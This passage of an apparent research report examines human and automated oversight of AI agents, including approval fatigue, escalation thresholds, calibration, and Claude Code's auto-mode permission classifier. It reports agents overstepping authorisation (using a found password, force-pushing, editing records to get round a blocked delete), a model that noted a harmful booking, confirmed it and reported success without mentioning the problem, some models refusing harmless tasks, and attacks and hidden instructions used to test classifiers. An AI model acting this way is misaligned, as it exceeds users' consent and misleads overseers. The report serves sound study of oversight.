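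That figure depends on what counts as a bad action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which goes beyond the task but hardly seems harmful. Only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. If the phone call is excluded, the share of bad actions blocked rises to about 68 per cent.

Hossain and colleagues tested 80 unpaid volunteers, divided into four groups of 20 that saw different amounts of information. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. Many of the unsafe actions looked harmless unless the reviewer knew what had come before. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, and nothing in the request reveals the problem.

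| Experiment and display | Share of actions that were bad | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: permission prompt | One per session | 86.4% | Not published | Not published |
| Yan: plain description of the action | 39% | 40.4% | 5.9% | About 8 seconds (mean) |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 50% | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds (median) |
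| The same, with the action's exact details | 50% | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 50% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 50% | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The frequency of bad actions may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's result. A reviewer who sees a bad action every second or third time has reason to keep checking, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare. None of these experiments varied the frequency while holding everything else constant, so its effect is uncertain.

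The benefit of better information is clearer. Adding the details, the instructions and the log lowered the miss rate from 55.0 to 32.5 per cent. Presenting the same facts as a statement of what the action would cause may have lowered it further, but the adjusted estimate ranges from a fall of 19.7 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people missed 7 of 30 cases with each display.

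Reviewers who saw more evidence also took longer and stopped more acceptable actions. For 2,000 refunds a day, spending 33.2 seconds on each instead of 16.3 would add more than nine hours of clerks' time a day. If 40 of the refunds were bad and the clerks matched the volunteers' rates, the best display would let them stop about 30 bad refunds instead of 18, but they would also stop about 278 acceptable ones instead of 163.

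### Automation bias, anchoring and loss of skill

Reviewers who are paying attention can still approve bad actions because of automation bias, which Mitchell and colleagues describe as the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A clerk who would have refused the kettle refund after reading the customer's message may approve it when a completed payment form is already on the screen.

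Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. One countermeasure is to hide the agent's proposal until the clerk has recorded a decision. This is an example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Mitchell and colleagues draw on, found that such designs can reduce overreliance on AI advice, although users may like them less.

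Similar designs can produce different results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested these functions on plans for AI-assisted writing. Asking people to examine the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental load. Users found "what if" prompts, which asked them to imagine alternatives, more helpful, but their decisions did not improve correspondingly. People's sense of control is an equally poor guide to how well a design works. Yan's participants reported high control under every arrangement, including the one in which they blocked the least.

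Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues cite as evidence a recent study at several medical centres that reported a risk of deskilling among endoscopists who had used AI in colonoscopies. The study was observational, so something other than the AI could have contributed.

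A related problem is that developers who review an agent's code never knew the code in the first place. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed spent a long time changing a font size because the agent had written the program. Others said they had to review everything again after each correction, in case the agent had altered something else.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They are arguing a position, and much of their evidence comes from older automation or from people who use AI to write and make decisions, so the effect on people who approve agents' actions all day is still uncertain. They add that the damage could spread if developers train a system on its approval record, because a tired reviewer's approvals would count as successes and training may then favour proposals that are easy to skim.

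### Fewer and larger decisions

The most direct way to reduce approval fatigue is to ask less often. For example, an agent can work freely inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would reach outside it. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84 per cent.

Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. Another group of 35 people set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category. The average number of prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked only 39.6 per cent of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6 per cent among people who decided on each action individually. The rules did not reliably save time either, once the time spent setting them was included.

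The rules settled little in advance, because people chose "ask" 114 times out of 140. When prompted, they approved 133 of 199 excessive actions, or 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent in the group without rules. Part of that difference arises because people who had chosen "never" did not receive the prompts. But this selection effect cannot explain why the group with rules blocked less overall, since the overall figure includes the actions that "never" rules stopped.

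Little direct evidence supports having people approve more at once. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, but the rejection rate does not measure how many harmful actions they catch. A retailer that switched from approving single refunds to approving batches of 20 would have to check whether its clerks missed a larger or smaller share of the bad ones.

### Planted errors

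The retailer can measure that miss rate by planting known bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many the clerks reject. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on how reliably these insertions measure an individual screener's performance, and recommend the method for people who oversee agents. Anthropic's experiment also used planted errors, one per person.

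Planting one error per person can give an estimate of a group's catch rate, but not an individual's. Suppose ten clerks each review 200 refunds a day, and the retailer adds two planted errors to each clerk's queue. This adds 1 per cent to the workload. After 20 working days, every clerk has seen 40 planted errors. A clerk who rejected 30 of them has an estimated catch rate of 75 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 60 to 86 per cent. For the whole team, 300 rejections out of 400 would give an interval of about 71 to 79 per cent. A month of planting errors at this rate can therefore reveal a substantial decline across the team, but it can identify only the weakest individual clerks.

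The planted refunds must not pay out if a clerk approves them. They should also look like real errors, which is harder. If nobody at the retailer has thought of the unread shipping log, none of the planted cases will depend on it, and the measured catch rate will be too high. Real errors that surfaced through complaints are good cases to plant, because the agent has already made them.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring clerks with planted cases is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people are judged by it. Clerks might learn to spot the planted cases instead of checking the real ones. They suggest that a clerk who misses a planted case should get a break, a change of task or retraining. The approval record already contains another signal, which takes less work to collect. If clerks decide faster and faster while their approval rate stays the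 same, their attention may be fading.

### Rotation and unaided work

Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks are the usual protection against fatigue. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, which indirectly supports these measures. But even if a break restored a tester's catch rate from 5 per cent to the 17 per cent seen early in sessions, the tester would still miss most dangerous commands.

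Rotation maintains skill better if it includes work without the agent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task unaided, so that someone in the organisation still understands it well enough to judge the agent. The retailer could draw 100 requests a day at random and give them to clerks without a proposal. The clerks would stay in practice, and their decisions would provide a comparison that isn't anchored by the agent's proposals, as in an observe-only run.

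Mitchell and colleagues advise against giving oversight to anyone who benefits when the action goes ahead, and against setting volume targets. A developer who uses a coding agent usually has this conflict of interest, because each rejection delays the developer's own work. The retailer can avoid the problem by not tying its clerks' pay to the number of refunds they clear.

### When approval earns its cost

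Approval is worthwhile when the losses it prevents exceed the cost of review. If *p* is the share of proposals that are bad, *m* the share of those that the reviewer misses, and *L* the loss from a bad action, each review prevents an average loss of *p* × (1 − *m*) × *L*.

Suppose a review takes a clerk one minute and costs 50 cents, and 2 per cent of proposed refunds are bad. If clerks miss 25 per cent of the bad refunds, approval breaks even when the loss from a bad refund is about $33. At the 86.4 per cent miss rate of Anthropic's testers, the break-even loss is about $184. Wrongly stopped refunds raise both thresholds, since each one creates more work and annoys a customer. Approval of the $60 kettle refund is therefore worthwhile only if the clerks are attentive, so the retailer needs to measure their miss rate before deciding whether to require approval.

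The case for human approval is stronger when actions are rare, consequential and hard to undo. Anthropic recommends its classifier for ordinary use but advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues make a similar distinction. One reads and approves every line of code that other teams will depend on, while another lets the agent "run wild" on a prototype.

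Approval is also more useful when the reviewer knows something the agent does not. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which agents working with a person outperformed fully autonomous ones, and notes that people can contribute context, preferences and expertise. For example, a clerk who opens the shipping log contributes context that the agent lacks.

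## Exception escalation: deciding which cases go to a person

A clerk who reads all 2,000 refund requests spends most of the day on cases the agent would have handled correctly. Exception escalation avoids this, but the retailer has to choose a trigger for referral before it knows which requests will go wrong. The trigger can be a fixed rule, a score from a separate model, or the agent's own decision to ask.

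### Fixed rules

A fixed rule sends an action to a person based on a recorded fact about it, such as the amount, the type of data involved or whether it can be undone. The retailer's limits of $200 per refund and three refunds in 90 days are fixed rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* suggests sorting actions by reversibility and by impact, meaning how much damage a wrong action would do.

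A rule that sends irreversible actions to a person may refer few cases. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public programming interface. Of these, 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Tool calls include steps that only read information, so the share would be higher among steps that change something.

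Fixed rules are predictable. The retailer can apply a proposed rule to last month's requests and count how many it would have referred to a person. If the harness enforces the rule, a customer cannot get around it by persuading the agent.

However, customers who learn the limit can claim $190 twice instead of $380 once. A rule also misses cases its author did not foresee, as with the kettle refund. In Yan's experiment, some of the agent's actions fit none of the four categories that people could set rules for.

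Rules that check one record at a time also miss harm that comes from a combination of facts. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 tasks involving this kind of harm, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. One page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, and another records that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. A rule comparing the two numbers would catch the problem, but the tasks draw on 150 different combinations, and somebody would have to think of each one. The added rules would also need upkeep. According to the design-patterns framework, a very fine classification becomes a maintenance burden, although a coarse one stops safe actions.

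### Scores from a separate model

A separate model can weigh many facts at once to score a proposed action, and the harness refers the action to a person if the score is too high. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies this to content moderation, using a second model to predict whether a language model's decision is correct. The scoring model can also use records that the agent never opened, so the retailer could give it the shipping log.

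How well the score works depends on which signal it uses. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compared several signals for predicting whether an agent would complete its task. The probability that the model assigned to its own output was the weakest. Changes in that probability during the task were usually more informative, and signals from inside the model gave the best predictions in all nine combinations of model and environment. A retailer that rents its model from another company usually cannot read those internal signals.

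In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a scorer on 125 coding-agent actions, most chosen to be hard. Some looked alarming but were harmless, and others hid a destructive command by encoding it. Rules scored the clear cases, and a language model, Claude Haiku, rated the rest from 0 to 100. Turan had judged 83 of the actions dangerous enough to need approval or a block. The scorer could have caught all 83 only by also stopping nearly all of the 42 safe ones.

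Deciding which cases to escalate is difficult partly because people disagree about what is dangerous. Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The "pragmatic" one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Simulated reviewers are a weak substitute for real ones, but a score cannot match everyone's judgement if the judgements differ this much. A written returns policy reduces this problem for refunds.

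### The threshold for referral

The break-even calculation for approval also gives a cut-off for referral, with *p* now the probability that a particular action is bad instead of the share of all proposals. Let *L* again be the loss from a bad action, *c* the cost of a review, and *r* the chance that the reviewer catches a bad action, which is one minus the miss rate. A review then prevents an average loss of *prL*. Ignoring acceptable actions that the clerk wrongly rejects, the retailer should refer the action when *prL* exceeds *c*, which means when

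*p* > *c* / (*rL*).

Suppose a customer asks for a $400 refund and a clerk needs four minutes, costing $2, to check the photograph and the shipping log. If the clerk catches 90 per cent of bad refunds, the threshold is 2 / (0.9 × 400), or about 0.6 per cent. If the clerk catches only 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the threshold rises to 2 / (0.136 × 400), or about 3.7 per cent.

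Fewer cases are therefore worth referring to a weak reviewer. If 2 per cent of $400 refund requests are bad, a careful clerk's review is worth its cost on every request, even without a score to flag suspicious ones. Review by a clerk who performs like the testers is worth its cost only on requests nearly twice as likely as average to be bad.

Improving the review would save the retailer far more than adjusting the threshold, because referring fewer cases doesn't make the weak clerk's errors cheaper. A $400 refund with a 3 per cent chance of being bad costs an average of $12 if nobody checks it. Including the cost of the review, that average falls to $3.20 with the careful clerk but rises to about $12.37 with the weak one.

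A price limit is the same rule with *p* held constant. If 2 per cent of refunds are bad whatever their size, a review costs $2, and clerks catch half of the bad refunds, then reviewing a refund breaks even at $200, the retailer's limit.

The formula can also allow for wrongful rejections. If the clerk rejects a share *f* of acceptable refunds, and each of those mistakes costs *K*, the condition becomes *p* > (*c* + *fK*) / (*rL* + *fK*). With *f* at 5 per cent and *K* at $10, the careful clerk's threshold rises from about 0.6 to 0.7 per cent.

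Reviewers' confidence can't replace planted errors as a way to measure *r*. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who completed programming tasks with an agent, and found that they were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

### Reject options and learning to defer

The threshold belongs to a family of rules dating to C. K. Chow's work in the 1950s on machines that read printed characters. Under Chow's reject option, the machine rejects a character, leaving it unidentified, if the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error.

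*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for language models. It treats the human's decision as correct, which sets *r* to 1 and gives a threshold of 0.5 per cent for the $400 refund. *LLM Performance Predictors* likewise counts every referred error as caught. Using these formulas sends too many cases to a person when reviewers are weak. With a reviewer like Anthropic's testers, the right threshold is more than seven times as high.

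A risk–coverage curve shows how well a score works at every possible cut-off. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone, and risk is the error rate among them. If 40 of the day's 2,000 refund decisions are bad, the risk at full coverage is 2 per cent. Suppose the retailer refers the 200 requests with the highest scores, and 24 of the bad decisions are among them. Coverage falls to 90 per cent and risk to 0.9 per cent (16 in 1,800). With a random score, only about four of the 200 would have been bad, and the risk would have stayed at about 2 per cent.

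Turan summarises the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. The scorer's area was 0.374. With 83 dangerous actions out of 125, a random score would have an area of about 0.66 and a perfect one about 0.30. The scorer ranked the actions fairly well overall, even though it was useless at the strictest setting. A retailer that can tolerate almost no errors should look at the part of the curve it will use, rather than at the average.

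Learning to defer goes further by training the referral rule itself. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) describes the system as learning this rule together with its predictions, and sending rejected cases to an outside expert. The rule can then take the expert's strengths into account. If clerks are good at spotting duplicate shipments but poor at spotting faked photographs, *r* differs between the two, and a request suspected of involving a duplicate shipment is more worth referring than an equally suspicious one with a possibly faked photograph.

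Such a system has to learn from incomplete feedback. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies systems that receive human feedback late and only on the cases they refer. If the refund agent stops referring store-credit refunds, it can no longer learn from the clerks' decisions that those refunds have started to go wrong. Referring a few at random would maintain some of that feedback.

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of possible answers. The retailer would use, say, 1,000 past requests with known correct decisions to set a cut-off, so that on new requests the set contains the correct decision at least 95 per cent of the time. The agent acts if the set contains only "pay" or only "refuse", and a clerk decides if it contains both.

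The method works however the data are distributed, but its guarantee holds only if new requests resemble the old ones, and they can drift. The guarantee is also an average over all requests. Suppose 40 per cent of requests produce a set with both answers. Those sets cannot be wrong, so if the overall error rate is 5 per cent, all the errors fall among the other 60 per cent, and the agent would be wrong on 8.3 per cent of the requests it handled alone. To decide whether that rate was acceptable, the retailer would still need to compare the losses from errors with the cost of review.

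### Miscalibrated confidence

The threshold works only if *p* is accurate. A score is calibrated if, among the cases it rates at 2 per cent, about 2 per cent turn out to be bad.

Suppose the true chance that a $400 refund is bad is 2 per cent, but the agent puts it at 0.5 per cent. That is below the threshold for referral to the careful clerk, so the agent pays, at an average loss of $8. Referral would have cost $2.80, including the average loss from errors the clerk misses. If the true chance is 0.1 per cent and the agent puts it at 1 per cent, the agent refers the case at a cost of about $2.04, when paying the refund would have lost 40 cents on average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost grows with the size of a constant bias in either direction.

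*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias on 100 difficult programming tasks, using models from late 2025. After an agent finished a task, another agent built on the same model reviewed the work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Actual success | Average estimate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
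| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |

The estimates were too high, and with AUROCs close to 0.5 they also barely separated successes from failures. Only the overestimation is easy to correct. Recalibration, which replaces each stated probability with the success rate observed at that level, removed almost all of the average gap between estimated and actual success for GPT-5.2-Codex, but it does not improve the ranking of tasks. If an agent succeeded on 35 per cent of tasks and gave every task a 35 per cent chance, its estimates would be calibrated on average but would not help in choosing which tasks to refer to a person.

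Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence in all three models. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates about equally for good and bad work. It lowered the other two models' estimates more for bad work, but with 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

Stated confidence is more useful in some settings. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence could rank cases, but it was consistently higher than the observed success rate and needed recalibration before it could be read as a probability.

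Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80 per cent, close to the true 78 per cent. But for particular groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 percentage points too low, on loan applications, to 27 too high, on abusive comments. The retailer should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of request.

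The retailer also needs many checked cases because its threshold is so low. Among 200 requests that the agent rates at 0.5 per cent, it would expect one bad refund if the rating is right and four if the true rate is 2 per cent. Chance variation can easily make these two rates hard to tell apart.

### Agents that ask for help

An agent that decides when to ask can respond to problems nobody listed in advance, such as a customer's message that contradicts the order record. But the decision to ask depends on the same judgement that may be wrong. In the kettle case, the agent has not opened the shipping log, so it has no reason to ask about a replacement.

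The best data on how often agents ask for human input in ordinary use come from Anthropic's February 2026 study of 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. The most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21 per cent), clarifying a vague or incomplete request (13 per cent), requesting missing credentials or access (12 per cent), and getting approval before an action (11 per cent).

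Anthropic takes the pattern as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty. It cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as a planning mode may influence it. Most of the stops concerned how to do the work rather than whether an action was safe. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), some of which the agent could perhaps have asked for.

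Even an agent that knows its accuracy may apply the wrong threshold for referring cases to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be, then asked whether to act on it or refer the case. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the stated accuracy passed about 53 per cent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to refer cases until it reached about 91 per cent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

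Instructions helped some models. GPT-5-mini's share of right choices rose from 64.7 to 75.8 per cent when it was told that an error was four times as bad as a referral, and to 87.1 per cent when it also reasoned for longer. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved unless it was given this ratio and also reasoned for longer. After training on worked examples of how to calculate the trade-off, it chose correctly almost every time. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure, and when that was missing, the trained model made one up and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

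### Benchmarks of when agents ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice that they lack information. In each of 300 programming and database tasks, three to five necessary details were removed, made vague or contradicted. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed one of those details. With all the details supplied at the start, the models solved 75 to 89 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved 4 to 24 per cent.

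The models failed in different ways. OpenAI's models rarely noticed the gaps and instead built on wrong assumptions. On database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro found more of the gaps but asked many irrelevant questions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A smaller model trained with rewards for relevant questions and penalties for irrelevant ones got better at asking and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

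Newer models do much better. In the current standings of Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.3, compared with 38.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 scores higher there than in the original results, so only comparisons within the standings are reliable. Even so, the best models now score close to what earlier models did with complete information.

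The software around the model, or harness, also affects how well instructions to ask work. In *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), instructions that pressed the agent to ask raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7 to 53 per cent, while the best instructions the team found for Claude Code raised its rate only from 3 to 15 per cent. A retailer that changes its agent's model or harness therefore has to retest its instructions about asking.

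An agent also needs to hold back when an action would be wrong. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right. The best of the 17 models tested, all from spring 2026 or earlier, was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which got both tasks right in 59.5 per cent of pairs.

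The models were no better at holding back when the task would change something than when it only called for a report. *L* therefore had little effect on when they chose to ask, which is a good reason to keep a fixed rule for actions that are irreversible or have a high *L*. Conflicting evidence was the hardest category, with an average of 28 per cent of pairs correct. When the problem emerged only during the work, 74 per cent of the failures came after the warning sign had appeared in a tool's output.

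When an agent asks a person for missing information late in a task, the answer often doesn't help. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld part of an agent's instructions and supplied it at different points in the task. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned a missing goal succeeded 40 per cent of the time. Supplying the goal a tenth of the way through raised this to 78 per cent, but supplying it halfway through raised it to only 44 per cent. Missing input data, such as which file to use, remained worth supplying until about halfway. When the agents could choose whether and when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked did so, on average, 43 and 50 per cent of the way through, which is late for a question about the goal.

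The SEAM tasks, published in November 2026, show that an agent can recognise a problem and still go ahead. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 carried out the harmful booking in 71 to 92 per cent of runs without extended reasoning, and in 18 to 52 per cent with it. Models flagged the harm when Zhou, Xiong and colleagues showed them the same screens and asked whether to proceed. One DeepSeek model noted the conflict in its reasoning in more than 80 per cent of its harmful runs, then confirmed the booking and reported success without mentioning the problem.

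Models from Anthropic and OpenAI caused the harm in at most 3.6 per cent of runs, but some kept the rate low partly by leaving work undone. Claude Opus 5 also stopped on 24 to 33 per cent of the harmless versions of the tasks. GPT-6.1-sol, at its low reasoning setting, had the best balance between avoiding harm and completing work, finishing 84 per cent of the harmless tasks.

Because a model can recognise harm and still not stop, a simple check before each payment might help the refund agent. The harness could show a model the same records and ask only whether the payment should go ahead. This would produce a separate score, even if it came from the same model, so the retailer would have to measure its miss rate and false-alarm rate, as with any other trigger.

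## Exception escalation in use: results and reviewer capacity

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, runs a separate check of this kind on the coding agent's actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan have started in auto mode by default since version 2.1.283.

### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes three tiers of action. The first covers reading and searching files, which changes nothing, and anything the user's narrow rules already allow. These actions go ahead without a check. The second covers edits to files inside the project folder, which also go ahead unchecked because the user can undo them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files outside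 the project. Auto mode ignores users' broadest rules, such as permission for any shell command, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick filter that gives a yes or no without reasoning and leans towards blocking. Any action it allows goes ahead. If it would block an action, the same model reviews the same material with reasoning and makes the final decision. The slower reasoning therefore runs on only a small share of actions.

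The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the output of the agent's tools, where an attacker could plant instructions. Without this information, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it.

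When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in one session. If no user is present, it ends the session instead. Auto mode therefore escalates much less often than the refund agent, which sends every flagged request to a clerk.

Users can write a rule that always prompts them for a particular kind of action. Anthropic's documentation warns that these rules match the beginning of a command. A rule for "git push", which uploads code, misses the upload if the agent puts an option between the two words.

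### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The most realistic test of its miss rate used 52 "overeager" actions from employees' sessions. In these, the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised, for example by using a password it had found.

| Test set | Actions | Measure | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
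| Real overeager actions | 52 | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only release actions that the quick filter would have blocked, so it can lower the false-alarm rate but never the miss rate. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous. On average, the quick filter alone would block about 849 harmless actions and miss 0.7 dangerous ones, while both stages together would block about 40 and miss 1.7. Adding the reasoning stage is worthwhile if a missed dangerous action does less harm than about 780 needless blocks. That is surely true of a deleted scratch file but may not be true of a deleted customer database.

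The limit of 20 blocks is also workable only if the false-alarm rate is low. At 8.5 per cent, harmless actions alone would use up the limit after about 235 checks, and the user would have to approve every action by hand again. At 0.4 per cent, that would take about 5,000 checks.

The 17 per cent figure is based on only about nine misses, so its 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 9 to 30 per cent. The sample came only from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. It therefore omits overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also find harder to detect. Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

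### Errors about consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to shared code). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's recorded history, and the classifier accepted the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

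These errors are hard to prevent because the same command can be right in one session and wrong in another. The classifier has to infer the limits of the user's permission from a few sentences that often do not mention them.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 tasks with a clear goal but a deliberately ambiguous scope or risk. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that went too far, partly because its classifier does not check edits to project files, which made up 36.8 per cent of the 253 actions that changed something. For instance, when the usual command for deleting stored files was unavailable, agents often edited the project's records directly, with the same effect. Among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3 per cent of the bad ones and blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones.

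The tasks were deliberately difficult, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. The gap for file edits is a more general problem. It comes from assuming that changes inside the project are easy to undo. That is true of source code under version control but not of a file that controls a running service.

In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with a newer version of Claude Code and two other products, Codex and Qwen Code, in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 out-of-scope actions (46 per cent) and 19 of 52 authorised ones (37 per cent), a difference that chance could easily produce. Its decisions were also inconsistent. It approved 13 of the out-of-scope actions in this test, but 10 and then 16 when the team resubmitted the same 24 on two other occasions.

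Looking for the cause, the researchers found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool's output. A typical rule was that the agent should delete only the user's own files. When the team added a sentence stating the permitted scope, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67 to 8 per cent, and its false-alarm rate from 42 to 2 per cent. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help.

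This is good evidence that consent was the main difficulty. It also shows an advantage of asking the user, who knows whose files the request was about. The added sentence also prevented errors earlier, since none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 further runs with the scope stated. However, Yang and colleagues took the sentences from the benchmark's answer key, which made them complete and correct. A real user would have to think of each restriction beforehand.

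A checker with a clear rule still needs the facts to apply it. In a common test procedure that the team ran with nine models, the checkers missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope job cancellations even when the scope was stated, because the command contained only a job number. Showing them the tool output that listed each job's owner reduced this to 4 per cent. Hiding tool output from the checkers therefore greatly increased the share of cancellations they missed, but the experiment did not include attackers, who are the main reason for hiding it.

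Explicit consent can also be uninformed. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user who told Claude Code to run a deployment tool. Auto mode allowed the requested command, but the tool also overwrote a source file. The paper's remedy is to run the command in a sandbox first and give the approver a short report of what changed.

### Harm in flagged sessions

By August 2026, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier and had evidence beyond the experiment with 1,053 testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote artificial attacks against the classifier, and in response Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Some of these attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the classifier to known examples.

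Another company, Trajectory Labs, hid hostile instructions in material the agent would read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because only 0.09 per cent of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks running.

The closest evidence to ordinary use comes from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, from accounts that allowed this use of their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had requested the harmful action. A grade of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto-mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions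 with manual approval.

The gap does not show that auto mode prevented harm, because users chose their own mode. A developer working on a live database, for example, has more reason to keep manual approval on. Riskier work may therefore have been more common in manual sessions, which would lead to more serious harm in them even if the two kinds of review were equally good.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 sessions involved serious harm in each mode, and the monitoring flagged all 20. If it flagged 317 of every 10,000 sessions under manual approval and 833 under auto mode, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic does not report what share of each mode's sessions it flagged. Both problems remain even though the difference held at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

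### The MASAI breast-screening trial

A randomised trial avoids these selection problems, and Swedish researchers have run a large one on breast screening. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every scan. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether an AI risk score could be used to decide which scans needed a second reader.

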